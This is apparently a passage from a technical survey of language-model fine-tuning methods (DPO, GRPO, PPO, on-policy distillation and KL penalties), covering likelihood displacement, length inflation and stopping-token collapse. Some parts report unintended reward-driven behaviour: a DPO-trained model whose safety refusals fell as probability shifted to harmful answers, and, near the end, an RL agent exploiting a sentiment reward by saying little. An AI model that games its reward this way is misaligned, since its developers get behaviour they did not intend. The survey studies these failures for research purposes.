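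Length explained more of the drift in the smallest model and in models held close to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with little capacity, or one limited to a small KL divergence, relies on the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad. The earlier calculation that longer answers require little KL divergence fits this idea, since better writing may require many more changes. But the same regression could also capture drift unrelated to length, for the reason given above.

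### Policies that fit the data equally well

The decline in quality is puzzling because DPO seems only to fit its data more closely. Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by showing that very different policies can fit the same data equally well. In their example, one prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The data compare A and B twice, with each winning once, and never include C.

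If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy does too. Each of the two comparisons then contributes ln 2, whatever the probability of C. A policy that gives A and B 0.5 each has the same loss as one that gives them 0.0005 each and C 0.999, and the loss stays the same as C's probability approaches 1.

The original KL-penalised objective does distinguish these policies. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, a policy that always produces C has a KL of 1.10 nats, and one that splits its probability equally between A and B has a KL of 0.41. The objective would therefore favour the second policy unless C had a high enough reward. DPO's loss contains log-ratios only for answers in the data, so it omits the penalty for moving probability to C.

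The problem can occur even when the labels are consistent. The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so the policy can cut both answers' probabilities by a factor of a thousand without changing the loss, and move that probability to answers that nobody has compared. Real datasets contain only two answers to most prompts, out of an enormous number of possible answers.

The argument shows that such policies are possible, but training might not find them. So Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose one of three actions at each step of a short sequence. They first fine-tuned it on a preferred sequence, then applied each of the three losses to a single pair. With all three losses, the network ended up giving substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, while both sequences in the pair became less probable.

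Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason for that last result in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They prove that the same DPO loss follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the data. Unlike a full KL divergence, a sum of π · log(π/ref) over only two answers can be negative, and it is lowest when each answer has 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. At the optimum of this objective, every answer in the data has at most 1/e of its reference probability, provided that some other answer has a reward at least as high.

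Their remedy, SquaredPO, replaces the KL penalty with one that is lowest when an answer's probability is unchanged. In effect, beta increases for an answer as its probability falls. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with a beta of 0.01 and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' summaries with the starting model's. DPO won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, so it avoided the decline but hardly improved on the starting model.

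### Why preferred answers become less probable

Of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% also lost probability in each of the next three with DPO, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where preferred answers become less probable on average while the loss falls. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same effect on held-out test pairs.

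Razin and colleagues showed that training can make the preferred answer less likely, even with a single prompt and one-token answers. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this did less harm because much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes".

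The cause is how a network represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and its logit, the score that is converted to a probability, depends on how well that vector matches the network's internal state. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the two vectors are similar, the part they share cancels, and the remaining direction may match a third token's vector better than either of theirs.

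In an invented example with one-dimensional vectors, "Yes" is at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The direction from "Never" to "No" is positive, so training moves the state upwards, towards "Yes".

| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| State moved by 1 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| State moved by 2 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 0.87 |

The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 8 to 59, as the loss requires, while "Yes" takes over.

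For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the network's internal states. Pairs with high scores contributed most to the displacement. In one experiment, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability shifted from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Filtering out the most similar pairs prevented this, and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers.

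*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) seems to contradict the single-prompt result. It reports that the preferred answer became more probable, as intended, after one training step on an isolated pair, and suggests that displacement arises when many related pairs interfere with one another. Such interference may make displacement worse, but Razin and colleagues show that displacement can occur without it when training on one prompt continues for longer.

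The probability of preferred answers can fall without harm. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on those same answers before DPO. If the reference model imitates them well, their average log-ratio is approximately −KL(ref ‖ π), which becomes more negative as the policy moves away from the reference. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the win rate first rose as this average fell, then declined. Whether the fall is harmful depends on which answers become more probable instead.

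### How lost probability can lead to repetition

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that the lost probability tends to go to outputs that were already likely. This happens because, when training directly lowers the log-probability of one token at a single position, the logit of every other token there rises in proportion to the probability it already has.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.099, and a rejected token has 0.001. A step of size 1 against the rejected token raises the first token to 0.68 and lowers the other two to 0.25 and 0.07. Pushing down a token that was already very unlikely has concentrated the distribution on the most likely token.

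*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links the squeezing effect in DPO to repetition, because the effect moves probability towards common tokens and phrases in which the model can get stuck. DPO could therefore produce very long answers without any preference for length. The effect should be weaker if the rejected answers are ones the policy would itself be likely to write, which may be one reason why DPO works better on fresh samples from the policy. The work also tests a simple remedy: making the rejected answers more probable through supervised training before DPO begins, which reduced the squeezing.

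*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces the effect to the updates that lower the probability of rejected answers. According to its analysis, these updates make errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

### Longer answers count for more in the loss

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and DPO weights every token equally, so a 300-token answer contributes three times as many token updates as a 100-token answer.

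Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that this makes DPO favour length. They compare the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities. The derivative for the preferred answer, divided by that for the rejected answer, has the size

π(rejected|x) / π(preferred|x).

Longer answers usually have far smaller probabilities, so the derivative is much larger for the longer answer. DPO therefore mainly makes the longer answer more probable when it is preferred and less probable when it is rejected. Making it less probable does not necessarily make the shorter answer more probable.

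This ratio exaggerates the imbalance. The two derivatives are equal in size when taken with respect to log-probabilities. The network's updates depend on the derivative with respect to a probability multiplied by the change in that probability, and this multiplication cancels the ratio. A smaller imbalance remains because the longer answer has more tokens to update.

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, LD-DPO, reduces the weight of the extra tokens. If the shorter answer has m tokens, it replaces the log-probability of the longer one with

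(sum over the first m tokens) + w · (sum over the remaining tokens),

where w is between 0 and 1. Setting w to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores everything past the shorter answer's length. Liu and colleagues tested the method on six models. The table gives mean answer length in tokens on AlpacaEval, with the length-controlled win rate in brackets.

| Starting model | Before DPO | DPO | Length-regularised DPO | LD-DPO |
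|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 (6.6%) | 266 (6.7%) | 198 (7.6%) | 208 (10.4%) |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 (23.5%) | 487 (25.5%) | 461 (26.3%) | 449 (28.2%) |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 (8.4%) | 235 (12.6%) | 155 (12.2%) | 144 (16.8%) |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 326 (38.3%) | 393 (40.2%) | 318 (41.1%) | 308 (44.0%) |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 (7.6%) | 204 (10.2%) | 168 (8.8%) | 155 (12.1%) |
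| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 373 (34.1%) | 437 (35.6%) | 365 (38.9%) | 356 (40.9%) |

DPO lengthened answers by 8% to 41%, much less than the doubling that Park and colleagues saw with Pythia. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, it shortened the Qwen2 instruct model's answers from 359 tokens to 321. Answers commonly grow longer under DPO, but how much depends heavily on the model and the prompts.

LD-DPO had the highest win rate in every row. The comparison favours it somewhat, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of w but only one setting of the length-regularised loss. The best w for the three chat and instruct models was between 0.3 and 0.6. Ignoring the extra tokens altogether gave worse results, so those tokens carry some information about quality.

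A further test on the Llama 3 instruct model casts doubt on the idea that DPO lengthens answers mainly by imitating long preferred ones. Reducing the weight of extra tokens only in preferred answers cut the mean length from 393 tokens to 352, and doing so only in rejected answers cut it to 351. If lowering the probability of long rejected answers discouraged length, lowering it less should have made the policy's answers longer. Those updates apparently made answers longer, perhaps by shifting probability to other outputs or by making the stopping token at the end of a rejected answer less likely. Length-normalised losses, which average log-probabilities over tokens instead of adding them, are another way to reduce the advantage of long answers.

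### Why Meta masked the stopping token

The stopping token appears at the end of both answers in a pair, so DPO raises its probability after the preferred answer and lowers it after the rejected one. If the policy's probability of stopping falls from 0.8 to 0.04 after both, each answer's log-probability drops by ln 20, or about 3.0, and the loss does not change. DPO therefore does not penalise a collapse in stopping that affects good and bad answers equally.

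Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that including special formatting tokens in the DPO loss could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta therefore excluded these tokens, including the ones that end an answer, from the loss for both the preferred and rejected answers. Meta hypothesised that tokens common to both answers give the model conflicting objectives, because training has to make them more and less likely at the same time.

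This would explain why the symptoms went in opposite directions. A network probably represents the end of a good answer and the end of a bad one in similar ways, so the two updates largely cancel. The remainder depends on incidental differences between the answers and could raise or lower the general tendency to stop.

Masking still lets the policy learn which length people prefer. If the preferred answer continues where the rejected one ended, training raises the probability of the tokens that continue it, which leaves less probability for stopping. The stopping probability can also drift because updates for other tokens change the same network.

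Meta made other changes that may have helped. It added a supervised loss on the preferred answers, with a weight of 0.2, to keep their probability from falling. It also discarded pairs in which annotators only weakly preferred one answer, and trained mostly on recent answers from its best models. Meta gives no figures for the effect of masking alone. The closest evidence is the experiment by Lai and colleagues described earlier, in which giving shared tokens less weight largely preserved the stopping probability.

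## Length growth that the reward did not ask for

Meta's trouble with the stopping token did not come from a preference for long answers. Training with a reward that does not depend on length can show how much answers grow without such a preference. For mathematics and programming problems, a program can often check the final answer. The reward is then typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whether the model wrote 50 tokens or 5,000. Researchers call this a verifiable reward.

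The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a pretrained model, using rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts DeepSeek's report that average answer length and performance both rose during training. Some of the growth in length may come from the way the training algorithm computes its updates, though many people took it as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

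### Dividing by the answer's length

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, called the advantage, which is negative if the answer scored below its group's mean. It then divides each token's contribution by the answer's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a long wrong answer therefore receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. With an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones.

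Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer answer also has more tokens to penalise, so the summed penalty grows with the length it is divided by. Both answers in the example have a total weight of −1.

The division matters anyway, as we can see from the constant-hazard model used earlier, with a stopping probability of 0.005. Suppose a single logit controls this probability. Penalising a stopping token lowers the logit, while penalising any other token raises it slightly, because making "continue" less likely makes stopping more likely. The table gives the push on the logit from two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1.

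| Wrong answer | From the stopping token | From the other tokens | Total | Total divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.995 | +0.495 | −0.5 | −0.0050 |
| 300 tokens | −0.995 | +1.495 | +0.5 | +0.0017 |
| Both | −1.99 | +1.99 | 0 | −0.0033 |

Without the division, the two answers' effects cancel and the policy's length stays the same. Dividing gives the short answer more weight, so the stopping probability falls. If both answers were correct, the signs would reverse and the policy would stop sooner.

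The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if correct and wrong answers had the same lengths, their effects on this logit would cancel on average. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes the bias as fairly small in GRPO, because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips the updates of whole answers and so discards many more tokens.

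But in a real network, the probability of stopping depends on the text. Training can make stopping less likely in text that tends to end in a wrong answer, and more likely in text that tends to end in a correct one. On hard problems most answers are wrong, so the average length would rise. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* predicts that low accuracy lengthens answers and high accuracy shortens them. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues similarly that, on a hard training set, the pressure towards length lasts until the model solves most of the questions. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested a supervised alternative to GRPO and found that the version trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote more than the version trained only on correct ones.

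Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length, and does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They used both GRPO and Dr. GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. Under both algorithms, answers lengthened as the reward rose. They kept growing under GRPO after the reward had begun to level off, while the growth slowed under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on five test sets were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. The algorithm therefore caused some, but not all, of the growth under GRPO.

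Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, so this comparison alone doesn't show which of them mattered. In *Magistral* (2025), a report on reasoning models, the French company Mistral tried normalising advantages within each group, within a larger batch and not at all, and saw no significant difference in how fast answers grew. The division by length is therefore the more likely cause. It seems to affect length more than accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected algorithm to repeat its comparison of training on correct and on wrong answers, and the trends in performance stayed the same.

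Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO programs they checked divide by length, although PPO's original formula does not. They suspect programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it makes no difference because every text fills a window of fixed length.

### The sign of the reward in PPO

PPO can favour longer answers even without that division. It spreads the difference between the final reward and the value function's estimate backwards from the end of the answer, and a setting called lambda controls how far. With the common value of 0.95, a token 50 places before the end receives about 8% of the difference, and one 100 places before receives less than 1%.

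Nearly all the blame for a wrong answer therefore falls on its ending, including the stopping token. In the worked example, if the final difference is −1, the stopping token again pushes the logit down by 0.995, while all the other tokens together push it up by only about 0.095. The total is −0.90 for both the 100-token and 300-token answers, so stopping becomes less likely. A positive difference of the same size makes stopping more likely by the same amount. With a lambda of 1, every token receives the full difference, and the totals are −0.5 for the 100-token answer and +0.5 for the 300-token answer, as before.

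Fatemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from PPO's average loss, which for an answer of T tokens is roughly proportional to

−R / (T · (1 − lambda)),

where R is the final reward minus the value function's last estimate. With an R of −0.5 and a lambda of 0.95, this is 0.1 for 100 tokens and 0.01 for 1,000. They infer that PPO favours long answers when the reward is negative and short ones when it is positive. A lower loss on long answers does not by itself prove that training makes them more common, since PPO's loss is only a device for computing updates. The calculation for the stopping token supports the conclusion more directly. Both arguments require the value function not to have learned to expect failure. If it predicted the negative reward exactly, R would be zero and the push would disappear.

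To test the idea, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer received a reward of −0.5, whatever its length, yet the answers grew longer. This is strong evidence that a policy can lengthen its answers without gaining any reward, though it comes from a single small model and four problems.

On unsolvable problems, GRPO made answers shorter instead. When all answers in a group fail, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty remains. The model quickly collapsed to answers of fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues suggest this was probably because short answers incur a smaller penalty. However, an exact penalty would have kept the model at its starting point, where the KL is zero at every length. The collapse may therefore have depended on how the training program estimated or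 averaged the KL.

Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to continue training the same small model on eight problems that it could sometimes solve, with no penalty on length. Across four test sets, its mean answer fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while mean accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. Accuracy fell by one to three points on each of the three mathematics tests but rose from 40.6% to 53.1% on multiple-choice science questions. The choice of training problems can therefore greatly affect answer length, even when the reward has no term for length.

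### When longer answers are more often right

Fatemi and colleagues regard the growth as a side effect of training that only occasionally helps. They note that correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the same small model's correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong answers 11,519. But these averages pool easy and hard problems, and answers to hard problems can be both longer and more likely to be wrong. The averages therefore don't show that a shorter attempt at the same problem would be more likely to be correct.

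A reward for correctness can also lengthen answers because the extra steps help. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the task of multiplying 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples write out the running product step by step, and the rest give only the result. After pretraining, the model likewise writes out the steps in a quarter of its answers, and it gets those right. It guesses in the rest and gets half of them right.

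Now suppose developers keep only the correct answers and train the model on them. Long answers are twice as likely to be correct, so the odds of a long answer double in each round. Their share rises from 25% to 40%, then to 57% and 73%. Greedy decoding switches to long answers once their share passes one third, which takes six rounds from a starting share of 1%. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simplified linear model. In their experiments with transformers, accuracy rose from chance to 100% as answers grew from one token to 50. This growth in length fits the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, in which long answers become more common if their rewards are higher on average.

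They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on school mathematics, with reasoning in only 5% of the examples. GRPO rapidly raised its accuracy to that of the best model fine-tuned with reasoning in every example, and its answers got longer. Accuracy and length then kept rising. But the experiment was designed so that the long examples contained useful reasoning, so it shows that growth in length can be useful, but not how often it is.

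*Magistral*, which describes a larger run, calls answer length the main resource behind the improvement. Mistral's researchers found the two directions in which the model's parameters had changed most during training. They moved the final model along those directions and measured the reward and mean length at each point. Between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens, the reward grew with the logarithm of the length, so going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens raised the reward about as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000. These models all lie near the path of a single run, though, so other things the model learned may have changed along with length.

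A model can improve without writing longer answers. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites DeepScaleR, an open model whose performance rose during its first 1,000 training steps while its answers got shorter. Both performance and length increased in the next phase. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the growth under verifiable rewards to inefficient reasoning, in which a model writes far more to raise its chance of success slightly. Verifiable rewards don't use a learned reward model, so developers can't address this growth by removing such a model's length bias. When Li and colleagues scaled the reward down for longer answers, the model used about a third fewer tokens on competition problems than with ordinary GRPO and was slightly more accurate, so part of the usual growth was unnecessary.

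*Residual Advantage* (2026) plots the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on verifiable rewards with additional guidance from a teacher model. The mean length of correct answers rose but stayed below about 4,000 tokens, while wrong answers grew to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the limit. The reward penalised length only in correct answers, so wrong answers could grow without penalty. These curves come from one run, and harder problems may account for some of the difference.

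Verifiable rewards don't always lengthen answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model either with verifiers or with a reward model. On mathematics, every trained policy averaged between 433 and 557 tokens, close to the original model's 466. On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, the original model averaged 668 tokens and the policies trained with verifiers averaged about 440. Training with the reward model shortened these answers to an average of 400 tokens when the training prompts were mathematics, and lengthened them to 729 when the training prompts were chat.

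A language model can also act as the verifier, which makes the reward partly learned. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained policies with a range of such graders. On professional legal and financial questions, mean length grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, and it grew with every grader. By the paper's own account, these results don't show whether the added length is useful detail or padding. One policy's answers collapsed instead, falling from a mean of 808 tokens to about one within 40 training steps.

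### A teacher's probabilities as a reward

On-policy distillation replaces the verifier with a teacher model, which assigns a probability to each token that the student model wrote. The reward for the token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

This per-token reward is learned, but it reflects how the teacher writes rather than what people prefer. Its sum over an answer, averaged over the student's possible answers, equals minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. A student that maximised this total would copy the teacher exactly, including the length of its answers. In practice, students' answers sometimes grow until most of them reach the token limit.

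Yang and colleagues, who measured the collapse in stopping probability described earlier, traced much of this growth to a mismatch between the tokens their student and teacher models used to stop. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, had only been pretrained and ended texts with an end-of-text token, while the teacher, Qwen3-4B, had been trained further as an assistant and usually ended with an end-of-turn token. At the end of an answer, the student gave the end-of-turn token a probability of about one in 100 billion.

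Suppose the student gives its own stop token a probability of 0.8, while the teacher gives that token 0.001 and the end-of-turn token 0.95. When the student stops, it receives a reward of ln(0.001/0.8), or −6.7, even though the teacher would almost certainly have stopped there too. The end-of-turn token would receive about +25, but the student practically never writes it. Training therefore makes the student less likely to use its own stop token without teaching it to use the teacher's. Yang and colleagues argue that computing the reward for the whole vocabulary at each position would probably not help much, because the update would still weight each token by the student's own probability.

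They compared four fixes over 200 training steps:

| Fix | Effect on answer length |
|---|---|
| The software accepts both tokens as endings when the student writes | Almost the same growth as before |
| The teacher's total stopping probability counts towards the student's usual token | Close to the teacher's length |
| Both models' stopping probabilities are summed, as if all stopping tokens were one | Close to the teacher's length |
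| The student may use only its usual stopping token, which also receives the teacher's total | Close to the teacher's length |

Accepting both stop tokens fails because the student rarely writes the new one and still receives a penalty for its own. Summing the two tokens' probabilities changes the reward itself. In the example, the total is 0.8 for the student and 0.951 for the teacher, so the reward for stopping is +0.17 instead of −6.7.

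Yang and colleagues then tested the summed version on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, again with a pretrained student and an assistant as teacher. It greatly reduced length and truncation. The Qwen3 and Gemma students' answers ended up fairly close in length to their teachers', while the Llama student's remained noticeably longer. In all three families, answers still grew at first before shrinking.

The Gemma result shows why a developer cannot rule out the problem by reading configuration files. Both Gemma models already accepted the same two stopping tokens, but each had learned to usually end its responses with a different one. After the fix, the student stopped reliably without switching to the teacher's token.

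Failing to stop also did not necessarily make the students worse at mathematics. Many overlong answers contained the correct result early, and some students became more accurate even though their answers grew much longer. The measured effect on accuracy depended on the grading program. One program searched only the last 300 characters for the answer, so it was more sensitive to text added after the solution.

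### A late collapse that the fix does not prevent

To see when such a mismatch develops, Yang and colleagues used K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from several stages of training. They used the final version as the teacher and each earlier copy as a student. All the copies accept the same stopping tokens. The pretrained copy mainly used the end-of-text token, but a copy from the stage between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning already gave the teacher's end-of-turn token substantial probability. Students from that stage or later did not collapse, and summing the probabilities of the stopping tokens made little difference for them.

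Unlike the Qwen3 student, the pretrained K2-Horizon student gave the teacher's stopping token a small probability that was still high enough for it to write the token sometimes, receive a reward and gradually switch to using it. Its answers grew at first and then levelled off at a higher length. But later in the 400-step run, the probabilities of both stopping tokens fell towards zero and almost every answer reached the length limit.

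Summing the stopping tokens made this late collapse more gradual but did not prevent it. Disagreement about which token to use therefore cannot fully explain the collapse, because the student had already learned the teacher's token in one run and the reward treated both tokens alike in the other. Yang and colleagues do not establish the cause.

### The push towards stopping that token-by-token updates omit

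Yang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the early growth that remains after the fix. Distillation usually updates each token according to its own reward and ignores the rewards of later tokens. It therefore leaves out the KL divergence that an answer would avoid by stopping but adds by continuing, because the student's later tokens will also differ from the teacher's.

Let p be the student's stopping probability at some position, and let C be the average KL divergence still to come after the next token, counted as zero if that token ends the answer. An update for the whole answer subtracts the future KL from each token's reward. In either update, the expected push on the stopping logit is p times the difference between the stopping token's value and the average value of all tokens. Subtracting the future KL leaves the stopping token's value unchanged and lowers the average by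 C. The whole-answer update therefore pushes the stopping logit up by

p · C

more than the token-by-token update does. Neither p nor C can be negative, so the omitted push is never negative.

Suppose the student stops with probability 0.2 and continuing adds 5 nats of KL on average. Then C is 0.8 · 5 = 4, and the omitted push is 0.8. The next table assumes that, if both models continue, they agree on the probabilities of the next token.

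| Teacher's stopping probability | Token-by-token push | Whole-answer push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.09 | +0.89 |
| 0.1 | −0.13 | +0.67 |

If the teacher is more likely to stop than the student, the token-by-token update still raises the stopping probability, but by less than the whole-answer update does. If the teacher is less likely to stop, the token-by-token update can lower the stopping probability while the whole-answer update raises it. The proposition therefore guarantees only that token-by-token training favours stopping no more than whole-answer training would, not that it makes answers longer.

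As the student becomes more like the teacher, C and the omitted push both shrink, which fits the pattern of early growth followed by recovery. The proof covers plain updates on fresh samples, with the loss summed over each answer. The experiments averaged the loss over tokens and used a more elaborate optimiser, so the proof applies to them only approximately. The omitted push also shrinks as p falls, so even a whole-answer update could be slow to correct a student that almost never stops.

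### Loops that the teacher expects

Luo and colleagues attribute the sudden growth in length in their distillation runs to repetition. The students were Qwen2.5 mathematics models, and the teachers were reasoning models with 7 billion parameters. Throughout training, tokens in repetitive text earned higher rewards than other tokens. They were rare at first and had little influence. After the collapse, they made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average advantage was four to nine times that of the rest.

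Repetitive text is easy to predict, and more so for the teacher than for the student. Suppose the student repeats itself with probability 0.9 and the teacher gives the repetition a probability of 0.99. Repeating then gives a reward of ln(0.99/0.9), or +0.10, and breaking off gives ln(0.01/0.1), or −2.3. The update makes the student more likely to keep repeating itself, so its next answers contain more repetition, which has more influence on the following update. Repetition can therefore spread even though the average reward at this position is negative, as it must be, since it is minus a KL divergence.

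This account and the mismatch of stopping tokens can both be correct. Yang and colleagues argue that a student must fail to stop before repetition can fill its answers, and that developers should check the stopping tokens before blaming the algorithm. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their students on 33,000 worked solutions before distillation, and the jump in truncation described earlier came only after a stable period. This timing seems to be evidence against a mismatch, which would suppress stopping from the start, but the analysis by Hou and colleagues suggested that a steady fall in stopping probability can also produce a sudden jump in length. Luo and colleagues tracked truncation, repetition and the probabilities of the tokens the student wrote. A record of total stopping probability would show whether it fell before the repetition began.

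The proposed remedy, Stable-OPD, adds a KL penalty and a supervised loss to the training. The penalty's reference model can be the student as it was before distillation. The supervised loss uses complete, correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so that some of the text in every batch ends properly. With OpenThinker3 as the teacher, Stable-OPD kept truncation and repetition flat in the smaller student. With a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, both rose slightly near the end of training, but much later and less than without Stable-OPD.

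Average accuracy on six mathematics tests also rose, from 28.9% with ordinary distillation to 36.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter student, and from 43.8% to 47.6% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Supervised training on the full set of solutions had reached 31.9% and 44.1%, better than ordinary distillation in both cases.

The correct solutions may have taught the student mathematics as well as how answers end. In a separate comparison with the smaller student, ordinary distillation reached 28.0%, adding the KL penalty raised this to 29.7%, and then adding the solutions as well raised it to 35.7%. Most of the gain came when the solutions were added, but Luo and colleagues did not report a run with the solutions and without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributes once the student has complete answers to learn from.

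## What a KL penalty holds in place, and what it lets through

A policy can behave very differently from its reference model even when its KL divergence from that model is small, contrary to what developers assume when they add a KL penalty. Many training programs also don't apply the penalty they are meant to apply.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues make the best case for the penalty. They interpret the optimal policy as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Beta sets how much the evidence counts, and two answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities from the reference model.

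Without the penalty, nothing keeps these proportions in place. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. Correct answers score 1 and the wrong one scores 0, so any mixture of the two correct answers earns the full reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse which mixture training reaches. In their idealised model, the log-odds of answer i against answer j change at the rate

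p(i) · a(i) − p(j) · a(j),

where p is an answer's probability and a is its reward minus the policy's average reward. The more probable of two equally good answers gains faster. In the example, the ratio between the correct answers rises from 1.5 to about 4.8 by the time the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 1%, and it keeps rising. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the ratio is 1.5 for every beta.

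Korbak and colleagues cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, stories, dialogue and computer code, in which training on a reward alone made text less fluent, less varied and more repetitive. They also note that methods which match a target distribution without maximising a reward work about as well as penalised reinforcement learning. They conclude that combining a reward with a penalty works because of the penalty rather than the pursuit of reward.

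The argument has a gap when the reward is wrong, because the Bayesian update then uses false evidence. If a reward model favours length, long answers are part of the target, and an algorithm that reaches the target exactly will produce them. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish choosing a bad target from failing to reach a good one. They also acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing beta.

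### An optimum with little variety

A small beta can remove most of the variety in a model's answers even when training works perfectly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with a beta as low as 0.001, the optimal policy gives almost all its probability to a single answer, because even slight differences in reward then change the odds enormously, as shown earlier. When two correct answers earn the same reward, lowering beta doesn't make the rarer one any more common relative to the other.

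Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, finds a further problem with rewards of 1 or 0. As the KL weight beta approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, which would preserve plenty of variety. But a real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, and the optimum is then whichever policy scores best on the objective among those the network can represent.

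Dymetman compares two such policies in an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy is close to the ideal distribution but gives a wrong answer 7% of the time. The other gives the same correct answer 88% of the time and a wrong answer 2% of the time. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats. The second policy's reward is 0.05 higher and its KL is 0.78 nats higher, so it scores higher on the objective whenever beta is below about 0.064.

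### An agent that learned to say nothing

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested whether a strict limit on KL keeps behaviour familiar. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The reference model was the pretrained version of Mixtral-8x7B, which also wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a small sentiment model scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens, so shorter turns left room for more rewards.

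The researchers first tried a KL penalty with a fixed weight. When the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty heavy enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They then designed a policy whose KL from the reference model, summed over the conversation, could not exceed a set budget. They raised the budget gradually during training, to 10 nats in four runs and 20 nats in three. They discarded one 10-nat run in which the agent earned much less reward than in the others.

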